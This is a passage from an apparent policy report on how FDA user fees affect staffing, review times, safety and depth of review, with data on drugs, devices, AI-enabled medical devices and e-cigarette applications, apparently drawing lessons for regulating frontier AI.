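Payroll forecasts give a better idea of the loss. Before the full effect of the cuts was known, the FDA expected to spend $1,031 million of fees on pay in fiscal 2026. It lowered that forecast by 12 percent, to $910 million, in the next edition of its plan, *FY 2023 – FY 2027 PDUFA Five-Year Financial Plan*. The new figure is 6 percent below what it spent in fiscal 2025, even though the average cost of an employee has been rising.

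The FDA forecast that its unspent drug fees would grow from $414 million to about $601 million during fiscal 2026, well above the 14-week limit on the reserve. It expected to have to lower its fees for fiscal 2027 if the forecast held. The application fee fell by 1.7 percent that year and the program fee by 5.7 percent, although base revenue rose by almost 6 percent. The fees most likely fell because of the oversized reserve, so companies were in effect getting back some of the money that the agency had not managed to spend on staff.

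Evidence on hiring since then is thin. The FDA expects its fee-funded payroll to recover to $981 million in fiscal 2027, but this is only a forecast. At a public meeting in August 2026, Mark Leahey, who negotiated for device makers, said that his side had expected "more bodies to be in seats" by then and hoped that hiring was now improving (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*). Leahey also wanted the new deal to credit unspent money back to companies if hiring falls behind. The deal would drop the annual hiring targets and penalties in the current device program and instead require the FDA to publish more about recruitment and retention.

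### What small firms pay

A fee of more than $4 million could keep a small company from applying, so a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first drug application. The agency can also waive fees to protect public health, or where a fee would be a serious barrier to innovation. Companies of any size generally owe no application fee for rare disease drugs. A sponsor doesn't pay again to resubmit a drug the FDA has turned down, and gets 75 percent of the fee back if the FDA refuses to file its application.

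In fiscal 2025, these exceptions covered about 43 percent of possible application fees. The FDA collected the equivalent of 68 full fees and gave up another 51.25. Of those, 39.25 were for rare-disease drugs, 10 for small businesses, and 2 for other waivers.

The FDA sets its rates by dividing a revenue target among the companies it expects to pay, so the exceptions cost the agency little and raise the fees for other companies. If every sponsor had paid, an application fee of about $2.5 million would have raised roughly as much as the actual fee of $4.3 million.

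Small device firms usually pay a quarter of the standard fee for the main types of submission. In fiscal 2025, 51 percent of the companies that submitted 510(k)s and 81 percent of those that submitted De Novo requests qualified as small, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

The proposed device deal would keep these reductions for small US businesses that file US tax returns, but foreign firms without such returns could not get them. Small US businesses could also have the annual registration fee waived without proving financial hardship. Congress still has to approve the deal, which would raise about $580 million a year.

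More than two-thirds of that money would come from registration fees, which manufacturers pay every year for each site. With about 30,000 registered sites, the average is roughly $13,000 or more per site. Like the drug program, the device program therefore relies mostly on companies already in the market. This allows low fees for newcomers but requires many established companies to pay.

### Does the money make the FDA dependent on industry?

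An agency that gets most of its money for drug review from drug companies may hesitate to displease them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studied the FDA for lessons about AI, links the 1992 act to industry capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. It cites a 2022 article in the medical journal *BMJ* by Maryanne Demasi, *From FDA to MHRA: Are Drug Regulators for Hire?* (The MHRA is the British drug regulator.)

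The FDA collected about $3.3 billion in fees across all its programs in 2024, out of a total budget of $6.872 billion, according to BioSpace's *FDA's User Fee Negotiation Teams Gutted by Layoffs*. Companies also help decide what the agency promises in return. In the latest round of talks on drug fees, the FDA met with the trade groups PhRMA, BIO and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, RAPS reported.

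These groups have bargaining power. In the 2026 talks, the FDA first proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials of a drug abroad. By April the two sides were moving toward a $2 million fee cut for companies that run them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). This is good evidence that industry can change the terms of the fees, but we can't infer much from it about whether industry can get a weak drug approved, which is the more serious charge.

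Defenders of the system reply that a company can't buy a decision. BIO says that fees don't change any safety standard, but it represents companies that pay them, and it took part in the negotiations. The rules are better evidence for the defenders' reply. The FDA pools the fees, so a sponsor's payment doesn't go to the team that reviews its drug. The statute sets the formula for the total, and the sponsor owes the application fee on submission, whether or not the FDA later approves the drug.

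That last point applies to only a fifth of the money. Companies pay program fees only for approved products, but this gives the FDA little financial reason to approve one, because the agency resets the fee each year to meet its revenue target. With 2,930 paying products instead of 2,929, the fiscal 2025 program fee would have been $138 lower and the planned revenue the same. An approval can bring in some extra money before the next reset, but even a full program fee, about $400,000 a year, is less than 0.03 percent of the target.

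The reply is therefore convincing about individual sponsors. It is weaker against the worry that the FDA depends on the industry as a whole, because the agency needs a new deal every five years and knows that thousands of jobs are at stake. Companies could use the talks to ask for faster reviews or easier access to reviewers, and tight deadlines might affect safety even if nobody discusses a particular drug. But companies also need enough reviewers to handle their applications, so they don't simply want a weak agency. In 2025, AdvaMed's head welcomed the news that the FDA would rehire some of the staff it had lost.

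Relying on public money would instead make the FDA dependent on Congress, which can withhold funding and often approves budgets late. The 2025 layoffs also showed that the government can dismiss reviewers even when companies pay their salaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants both sources of funding to continue. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), it urged Congress to renew the drug fees well before the deadline and stressed that by law they cannot replace public funding.

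Having many payers helps limit the influence of any one of them. A company with 100 fee-paying drug products would have owed about $40 million in program fees in fiscal 2025, less than 3 percent of the target. If five companies paid equal shares of a regulator's fees, as could happen with frontier AI developers, each would provide 20 percent, and the regulator would have much more to fear from losing one.

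## What review before sale costs in time

Drug companies agreed to pay user fees mainly to get faster decisions. But the regulator's review is only one of three delays a new drug faces, and fees mostly affect that one.

The longest delay is testing before submission. In the early 1990s a drug took an average of 12 years to go from the start of development to approval, according to BIO, and companies spent most of that time on laboratory work and trials. The FDA's rules don't cause all of this delay, since a careful company would do some testing anyway. The second delay is the review itself, from submission to the first decision. The third occurs only if the FDA turns the application down, and the company has to fix the problem, resubmit and wait again.

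A refusal can double the wait for approval. Suppose the FDA takes 12 months to turn down a new drug and the sponsor needs six months to fix the application. The agency allows itself another six months to review a major resubmission, so approval comes two years after the first submission instead of one. Most applications filed in fiscal 2024 avoided this delay. The FDA reports approving 68 percent of standard applications in the first round, up from 50 to 56 percent in the previous four years.

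The FDA can shorten the first delay by letting a sponsor do some of the studies after approval. Patients get the drug sooner, but they and their doctors have to wait for the results of those studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many such studies of drugs and devices are behind schedule or overdue.

### Review goals and actual times

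For new active ingredients and biological products, the FDA aims to finish a priority review in 6 months and a standard review in 10. The review period starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so these goals mean 8 and 12 months from submission. Priority review is mainly for drugs that treat a serious condition and would significantly improve safety or effectiveness. The device goals in the fee agreement for fiscal 2023 to 2027 are measured in "FDA days", which exclude the time a sponsor spends answering the agency's questions.

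| Submission | Time limit | Share to decide on time |
|---|---|---|
| New active ingredient or biological product, priority | 8 months from submission | 90% |
| New active ingredient or biological product, standard | 12 months from submission | 90% |
| Other new drug application, priority | 6 months | 90% |
| Other new drug application, standard | 10 months | 90% |
| Resubmitted drug application | 2 months if minor, 6 if major | 90% |
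| PMA | 180 FDA days, or 320 with an outside panel | 90% |
| De Novo | 150 FDA days | 70% |
| 510(k) | 90 FDA days | 95% |

No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines for new drugs (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). The agency can also meet a deadline by refusing the drug, because the goal is to reach a decision. Review goals therefore limit the second delay but not the third.

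Reviews are much faster than they were before user fees. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) measured the time from first submission to approval for 1,355 new drugs. The periods in this table start and end with the successive fee acts.

| Period of approval | Standard, median months | Priority, median months | All drugs, median months |
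|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1992 | 33.5 | 21.6 | 26.6 |
| 1992 to 1997 | 22.9 | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| 1997 to 2002 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 2002 to 2007 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 2007 to 2012 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 2012 to 2017 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

These times include any months a sponsor spent fixing a rejected application, but they leave out drugs the FDA never approved. Waits also became more predictable. The middle half of review times spanned almost 24 months before 1992 and about four months after 2012.

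Most of the improvement came in the first ten years. Since 2012 median times have matched the review goals, 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones, and the FDA estimates the same for fiscal 2025. Priority reviews became slower on paper because the 2012 deal started the clock for new active ingredients and biological products after the 60-day check instead of at submission. The agency evidently tends to use the time it has. Hiring more reviewers might improve their work or prevent late decisions, but it probably wouldn't speed up a typical approval unless the FDA and industry also agreed on shorter goals.

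The median for all drugs fell partly because more of them qualified for special treatment. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 49 percent of the drugs approved before the 1992 act had at least one special designation or used an expedited pathway, compared with 74 percent of those approved after mid-2012.

### Recent performance

The FDA met all 10 of its review goals for drug applications and supplements submitted in fiscal 2024, deciding at least 93 percent of submissions on time in every category. By the end of September 2025, it was meeting 8 of the 10 goals for fiscal 2025. In each of the other two categories, it had missed one deadline out of only six or seven that counted so far.

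We can't infer much from these results about the effect of the 2025 staff cuts. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had decided only 4 of that year's 30 standard applications for new active ingredients and biological products, and decisions on the other 26 were not yet due.

The FDA does worse at meeting sponsors on time. Its 32 procedural goals for fiscal 2024 mostly concern meetings and written advice, and it missed 7 of them. Type B meetings, a common type, take place at milestones such as the start of human trials. The agency aims to schedule 90 percent of these within 60 days of the request, but it managed 63 percent in fiscal 2018 and 78 percent in fiscal 2024, according to FDA slides. Late advice can hold up a trial, and review times don't include that delay because the sponsor hasn't submitted its application yet.

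There is less evidence about decision dates in 2026. The final results for fiscal 2025 are due in the FDA's next annual performance report. In *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, that it was still recovering from the previous year's departures, and that the shortage is affecting drug companies. The shortage could clearly cause the FDA to miss decision dates, but the number of vacancies doesn't show how many it has missed.

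The FDA also seems to have quietly shelved its fastest kind of review, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. The program, called the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, began as a pilot in 2025 and aimed to decide on selected drugs within one to two months.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a harmful product, or it can keep a good one from patients by rejecting or delaying it.

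Delaying a good drug is a harder mistake to see than approving a dangerous one. A dangerous drug can be withdrawn, and investigators can look for the patients it harmed. But if a good drug arrives a year late, nobody can say which of the people who died of the disease in the meantime it would have saved. Officials may have to explain to Congress why they approved a dangerous drug, but they seldom have to explain why they delayed a good one, which gives the agency a reason to be too cautious.

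BIO reports that before 1992, companies sold more than 70 percent of new medicines overseas first, and that almost 60 percent were on sale abroad for over a year before the FDA approved them. People called this delay the "drug lag".

The first mistake can also be hard to detect. Heart attacks are common, so a drug that causes more of them may not arouse suspicion for years.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose ten drugs are waiting for a decision. Nine are good, and each would give patients 1,000 extra years of life for every month on the market. The tenth would cost patients 60,000 years of life before anyone withdrew it. If reviewers take one more month over all ten drugs, patients lose 9,000 life-years from the good ones. The extra month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catching the bad drug by more than

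9,000 / 60,000 = 15 percentage points.

A regulator doesn't know these numbers when it sets its deadlines. Researchers have tried to estimate them afterwards by studying what happened when fees made reviews faster.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied whether deadlines make reviewers hurry. In March 2008, he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label. In the first version of the study, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

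CTV News reported that the near-deadline group included some notorious drugs, such as the painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. It also included Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Janet Woodcock, the center's head, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had doubts about safety.

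KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes a correction that Carpenter published in July 2008. He admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records were missing many too, and he put his raw data online. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

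The gap remained after the correction, but it depends on few drugs. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Moving four of the 13 into the other group would shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to about 4. The result therefore depends heavily on the dates used to sort the drugs, and the two sides seem to have disagreed about those dates. Throckmorton said that most approvals came at or near the deadline, but only 28 percent of the drugs in the study were classified that way.

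Another possible explanation, besides haste, is that reviewers take longer over risky drugs, which would then cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. This doesn't fit the result well, because the hardest cases should run past the deadline, and the study counted those in the comparison group.

Many safety problems had probably not yet been discovered when the study appeared. It covered drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, so the newest had been on sale for only about three years. The systematic review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier finding that only half of new black box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

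Carpenter and three other colleagues again found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

### Does a shorter review make drugs less safe?

A review can be short without being rushed at the end, so the effect of shorter reviews is a separate question. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski (2008) combined several databases on drugs introduced in the United States from 1992 to 2002. He found no link between the length of the FDA's review and the number of serious adverse events, after allowing for factors such as how novel each drug was and how soon it reached the US market.

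This result is compatible with Carpenter's. An agency that plans a six-month review and has enough staff may do the work as well as it once did in two years, when applications spent much of the time waiting. The danger may come in the final weeks before the deadline, when questions are still open.

Grabowski did find more serious events among drugs that reached the United States sooner after their first launch abroad. One likely reason is that a longer delay lets American regulators and doctors learn from patients in other countries. BIO says the United States is now routinely the first country to approve new medicines, so American regulators and doctors often have to discover rare side effects themselves. Grabowski notes that trials before approval can't detect many of these, and suggests spending some of the fees on monitoring drugs after launch, a use that Congress had greatly expanded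 in 2007.

Other papers report that faster approval is more dangerous, but "faster approval" doesn't always refer to a faster review. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approvals to more safety problems after launch. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a finding that drugs approved through accelerated pathways are 3.5 times as likely to receive a black box warning later. These pathways can allow a drug to be sold after fewer or shorter trials, so patients may face more risk because there is less evidence, however long the FDA spends reviewing it.

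### Counting life-years gained and lost

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) tried to compare the benefits and harms of the fee acts in life-years. When the FDA approves a drug sooner, patients can use it earlier and the company can sell it for longer before its patent expires. The paper estimated that faster access under the first two acts saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

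Philipson and colleagues deliberately made their estimate of the loss high. They blamed the fee acts for every safety withdrawal since 1992 among the drugs they studied, and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

The researchers estimated the life-years gained indirectly, by converting a benefit they had first estimated in money. Philipson and Sun put the same gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which matches the life-years figure if each life-year is worth $100,000. That sum includes company profits as well as benefits to patients. If a life-year is worth $300,000, the same sum equals only about 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, which is not far above the maximum loss.

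The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the bottom of the range, putting the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion. Companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of this, and consumers received $7 billion to $20 billion.

The estimate of harm has a more serious weakness, because Philipson and colleagues based it on reports of suspected side effects that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA. Many side effects go unreported, and the agency warns against using the reports to calculate how common a side effect is. For Vioxx, they estimated 1,349 deaths.

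David Graham and colleagues reached a far higher figure in a 2005 study in *The Lancet*. They compared patients of a California health insurer who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers. From the difference they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44 percent of those patients died, as they assumed, the drug killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death cost 16.2 years of life. The loss from Vioxx alone is then

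- low estimate: 38,720 × 16.2 = 627,000 life-years
- high estimate: 61,600 × 16.2 = 998,000 life-years.

Even the low estimate is twice the largest estimated gain from faster reviews of all drugs. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these deaths were the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions, not real deaths.

If Graham's figures are roughly right, the supposed upper limit on harm is far too low. That doesn't show that the fee acts did more harm than good, because the deaths count against faster review only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market or led doctors to prescribe it less. If reviewers had taken an extra year and then approved the same drug with the same label, much of the harm might still have happened, but later.

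### What the fees bought

User fees almost certainly made reviews faster. The law that introduced them brought in money, nearly doubled the review staff in ten years and set deadlines. Over the same period, the median review time for new drugs fell by more than half. The money, staff and deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Comparing the years before and after 1992 also can't show what would have happened without the act. According to an NBER summary, the FDA would never approve a product on the kind of evidence available about its own policies.

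The median review fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 act to 9.9 months after mid-2012. The saving of almost 17 months is more than half of the earlier review time, but only about 12 percent of the 12 years that BIO gives for developing a drug in the early 1990s.

The studies give more reason to worry about the effect of deadlines on safety than about the effect of extra reviewers. Carpenter and his colleagues argued that the FDA could be just as efficient, with less risk, by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times). Their evidence is limited, but the distinction is useful in designing a fee system, because a regulator could charge fees and hire reviewers without promising a decision by a fixed date. Companies would probably be less willing to pay, though, since predictable decisions are part of what they want in return.

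## How closely the FDA examines each product

A regulator can meet its deadlines by examining less, so the FDA's record on speed is weak evidence of how closely it reviews products. The depth of a review depends on the evidence the agency requires and the time its experts spend checking that evidence, which don't always increase together. For example, the maker of a generic drug doesn't have to run a new trial to show that the drug works, but FDA staff still spend most of a working year on the application.

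### Staff hours per application

Congress requires the FDA to publish the average number of staff hours that each type of application takes. The hours in this table are for fiscal 2025 and come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* and *Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* report. The submission counts are for fiscal 2024 for drugs and fiscal 2025 for devices.

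| Type of submission | Average staff hours | In 40-hour weeks | Submissions in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New active ingredient or biological product | 7,849 | 196 | 73 |
| Other new drug application | 2,922 | 73 | 56 |
| PMA | 2,077 | 52 | 90 |
| Generic drug application | 1,663 | 42 | 712 |
| De Novo | 717 | 18 | 69 |
| PMA supplement for a significant change | 174 | 4 | 215 |
| 510(k) | 104 | 3 | 4,151 |
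| PMA supplement for a minor change | 28 | 1 | 276 |

A drug with a new active ingredient gets nearly four staff-years of review, about 75 times as much as a 510(k) device. The true gap is probably wider, because the drug figure covers work on the application and presumably leaves out the earlier years of meetings and trial oversight.

Individual reviews vary a lot around these averages. A simple device may need one reviewer, while a complex one may need six or more, each checking a different area, such as sterility, software or cybersecurity. The 510(k) average also includes submissions that outside organizations review first, which should take FDA staff less time.

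The average number of hours per application can also rise without anyone reading more closely. For drugs, the FDA adds up the hours its staff recorded over three years and divides them by the number of applications submitted in those years. The average for generic drugs rose by 20 percent in one year, from 1,385 hours to 1,663. But the number of generic applications fell from 712 to 468 in the same year, which may explain part of the rise.

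### A few deep reviews and many light ones

Multiplying the hours by the number of submissions gives a rough idea of how the FDA divides its effort among devices:

- 510(k): 4,151 × 104 = about 432,000 hours
- PMA: 90 × 2,077 = about 187,000 hours.

PMAs make up 2 percent of the device submissions in the table but take 26 percent of the hours. The 510(k)s make up 86 percent of the submissions and take 61 percent of the hours.

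Reviewing all the device submissions in the table takes about 713,000 hours, or 343 staff-years. According to the FDA, the device program used 2,048 staff-years in fiscal 2025, so these reviews took only about a sixth of its staff time. The rest includes management, leave, trial oversight and advice to companies before they submit, which companies requested 4,502 times that year. Similarly, at the average rates, the 129 original applications for brand-name drugs and biological products in fiscal 2024 would take about 354 staff-years, or one-seventh of the staff time available for direct review. An agency that hired only enough people to read applications would therefore be much too small.

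Most new devices get the light review. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2025, compared with 27 through De Novo and 41 through PMA.

The FDA's lighter review, the 510(k), still involves real scrutiny. By the end of September 2025, reviewers had finished their first detailed look at 2,989 of that fiscal year's 510(k)s and had asked for more information about 1,976 of them, or two-thirds. They rarely refuse a device outright. Of the 1,914 submissions they had decided, they found only 45 not equivalent to an earlier device, though these early decisions probably include a disproportionate number of easy cases. Some weak submissions also drop out before a decision. About 14 percent of the 3,657 510(k)s the FDA took in during fiscal 2024 later closed without a decision, for example because the company withdrew.

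### The evidence behind AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorized 1,430 medical devices that use AI by the end of 2025, and 1,376 of them (96 percent) came through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Most of the devices help doctors read scans. If each of these light 510(k) reviews took the average 104 hours, together they took about as much staff time as reviewing 18 new drugs.

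In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence on every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They first ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names alongside terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of its 510(k) decisions and searched for papers that cited those numbers. Reviewers read the trial records by hand to see what each trial had measured.

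| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial that mainly measured patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit rather than patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Only nine enrolled more than 500 people. Radiology had just three trials for 1,059 devices.

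The paper describes the 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned each study before collecting the data. But its table lists four as retrospective, so the number of prospective trials is more likely 30.

Even the corrected number says little about how many devices companies have tested. The method could find a trial only if the company had registered it and the FDA's summary gave the registration number. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed private company studies, and they did not systematically look for unregistered ones. Other researchers have found far more testing:

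- Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. They found prospective data for 53 and randomized trials for 6.
- An earlier study found 148 devices with prospective testing, including 22 with randomized trials, as MedTech Dive reported.
- A study of 903 devices found that 505 of them, or 56 percent, had clinical performance studies when the FDA cleared them, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*.

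The finding about patient outcomes is stronger because Lin and colleagues used a different method on an overlapping set of devices and also found only three whose summaries reported patient outcomes. Evidence that these devices improve patients' health seems very rare.

All of this research depends on what the FDA makes public. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the agency added 211 devices to its list, it left out most of the information in the companies' applications. Lin and colleagues found no study design in 47 percent of the summaries and no sample size in 53 percent, but the FDA's reviewers may have seen both. The agency says the devices on its list had "a focused review" of their overall safety and effectiveness, which considered whether the studies were diverse enough (AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled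 medical devices*), but doctors and patients can't check this.

### Do these devices need outcome trials?

Many AI-enabled devices do a limited job, so a simpler test may be enough for them. The maker of THINQ, a brain-imaging program, compared the program's results with expert-labelled images and checked whether repeat scans gave consistent results. These tests are sensible for a program that only measures what is on a scan.

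Outcome trials can also be impractically large. Suppose a program helps doctors find a disease earlier and cuts the death rate among patients from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, a trial needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 73,000

patients in each of two groups, where *p* is the average death rate (0.019) and *d* is the difference (0.002). Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, which would be far too few to detect an effect of this size.

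The case for an outcome trial is stronger when a program's output decides who gets treated. An accurate program can fail to help if doctors ignore its warnings, or do harm if they trust it too much, and neither problem would appear in a test on stored images. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or by how closely a doctor supervises them, so we can't tell from their study how many of the 1,357 should have had such a trial. The study also has no comparison group of devices without AI, which may have just as little outcome evidence.

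Few reports link these devices to serious harm. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported problems, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 of the 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, mostly because of software faults. But this is weak evidence of safety, because if a doctor relies on a program and misses a tumour, nobody may trace the mistake to the software.

### Comparing each device with an earlier one

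Critics of 510(k) object that the earlier device in the comparison may have had little testing. It may have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, so a series of products can all depend on weak evidence.

Small losses in quality could also add up. Suppose the first program of its kind finds 90 percent of tumours, and the FDA accepts a new one if it finds at most 2 percentage points fewer than the program its maker compares it with. If each maker uses the previous program for comparison, the fifth new program could pass while finding only 80 percent, though the FDA would have rejected it in a direct comparison with the first.

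Lin and colleagues warn that risks could accumulate in this way. They also cite a finding that a third of the AI-enabled devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that for 22.8 percent of the devices it covers, the company did no clinical testing of its own and relied on technical or clinical similarity to an earlier device.

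This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that devices have become worse. Companies have commercial reasons to improve on older products, and the studies looked for missing evidence. They didn't measure whether performance changed from one generation to the next.

Generic drugs largely avoid the problem because each maker compares its copy with the original drug, not with the latest copy. A regulator could similarly set a minimum accuracy that all new software must reach.

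The main defence of tiering is that expert time is limited, so the FDA should spend it where mistakes would do the most harm. Giving every 510(k) as many hours as a PMA would require an extra

4,151 × (2,077 − 104) = 8.2 million hours

a year, or about 3,900 staff-years. That is nearly twice the current staff of the whole device program. Companies would also have to produce much more evidence, and patients would wait longer for minor improvements to familiar products.

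This is a strong argument for having tiers, but a weaker one for the FDA's boundaries between them. The agency has to judge a product's risk before it knows much about the product, and the risk of a program that reads scans depends partly on how doctors use it.

### Studies after approval

Companies often finish late, or never finish, the studies they are supposed to do after a drug is approved. Moore and Furberg (2014) found that companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31 percent), though some of the others may not yet have been due. The overdue studies that Hilzenrath reported in 2026 suggest that the problem has continued.

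The FDA has less power over a company at this stage, because the company earns money whether or not it finishes the study. The agency may also hesitate to take a drug away from patients over missing paperwork or a slow trial.

Problems with products already on the market also create a lot of work. At the *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Zuckerman cited an analysis by the company Device Events, which found that reports of harm or malfunction involving devices had risen from 65,000 a month in 2015 to 225,000. The rise could reflect more devices in use or better reporting rather than more dangerous devices. But even if the device program's entire staff did nothing except review these 2.7 million reports a year, they would have only about an hour and a half for each. Zuckerman argues that companies should pay extra fees for monitoring products after sale and for necessary inspections.

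### Factory inspections

Inspections let the FDA check a company between product reviews. The agency reports that in fiscal 2025 its inspectors made 563 routine inspections of sites connected with generic drugs, 317 of them abroad. These figures don't cover all drug factories, and the number of separate visits may be lower because one visit can count as more than one type of inspection.

Inspectors issued a written list of possible violations after 387 of the routine inspections, or 69 percent, but most of these cases did not lead to a warning letter or other formal action. Across the generic program's inspections, the median time from the start to the written list was five days.

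Getting a company to fix serious problems takes much longer. The median time from the written list to a warning letter was 169 days. The median time from the warning letter until the FDA considered the problem solved was 945 days, or more than two and a half years. This includes the time for the company to make repairs and for the FDA to inspect again. Some companies never fix the problems, and their cases stay open indefinitely.

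The FDA also appears to have fewer people for this work. Generic drug fees paid for 320 staff-years in its inspection office in fiscal 2024, but only 196 in fiscal 2025. For brand-name drugs, the office's staff-years fell from 155 to 128, counting both fees and public money. But the FDA reorganized the office in 2025 and moved its compliance work to the drug center, so these figures probably overstate the loss of inspectors.

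The FDA has agreements that let it rely on drug inspections by the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The 563 inspections do not include these foreign ones. The agreements save American inspectors some trips, but they don't help with factories in countries without one.

### How many companies get close attention

The FDA examines drugs much more closely than most devices. Even a generic drug, which needs the least new evidence of any drug in the table, gets about 0.8 staff-years of review. In fiscal 2024 the agency received 841 original applications for brand-name and generic drugs and biological products. Reviewing them all at the average rates would take about 920 staff-years. Some companies submitted several applications, so there were fewer than 841 companies, but probably still hundreds.

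That is strong evidence that close review of products is possible with more than a handful of companies. It doesn't show that the FDA can review the products of thousands of companies this closely in the same year.

Most of the thousands of firms the FDA oversees are device companies, and it examines most of their products briefly or not at all. The device program's staff time averages about 140 hours a year for each of roughly 30,000 registered sites, and a large part of that goes to a small number of high-risk devices. The FDA's figures give no indication that a typical device company gets anything close to the full-time team that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest US bank groups.

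## What happens when applications outnumber reviewers

The FDA can spend nearly four staff-years reviewing each drug with a new active ingredient because sponsors submit so few. Premarket approval has worked much less well for e-cigarettes and tests that medical laboratories make for their own use. The European Union has had similar trouble with medical devices. In each case, the new rule covered an industry that was already selling thousands or millions of products.

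### E-cigarettes: millions of applications

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 forbids companies to sell a new tobacco product unless the FDA finds that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to weigh smokers who might quit against people, especially teenagers, who might start using nicotine.

In 2016 the FDA extended these rules to e-cigarettes but let companies keep selling existing products for a few years without approval. A federal court then ordered manufacturers to apply by September 9, 2020. Products with an application could generally stay on sale for up to another year, according to *Perspective* (Zeller, 2021), which Zeller wrote while he headed the agency's tobacco center.

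The center had little practice. By July 2020 it had received only 650 applications of this kind since it began regulating tobacco, according to UCSF (2020). The FDA then received these applications for e-cigarettes:

| Fiscal year | Applications |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,015,786 |
| 2021 | 17,362,570 |
| 2022 | 1,219,257 |
| 2023 | 14,168 |
| 2024 | 3,127 |
| 2025 | 24,766 |

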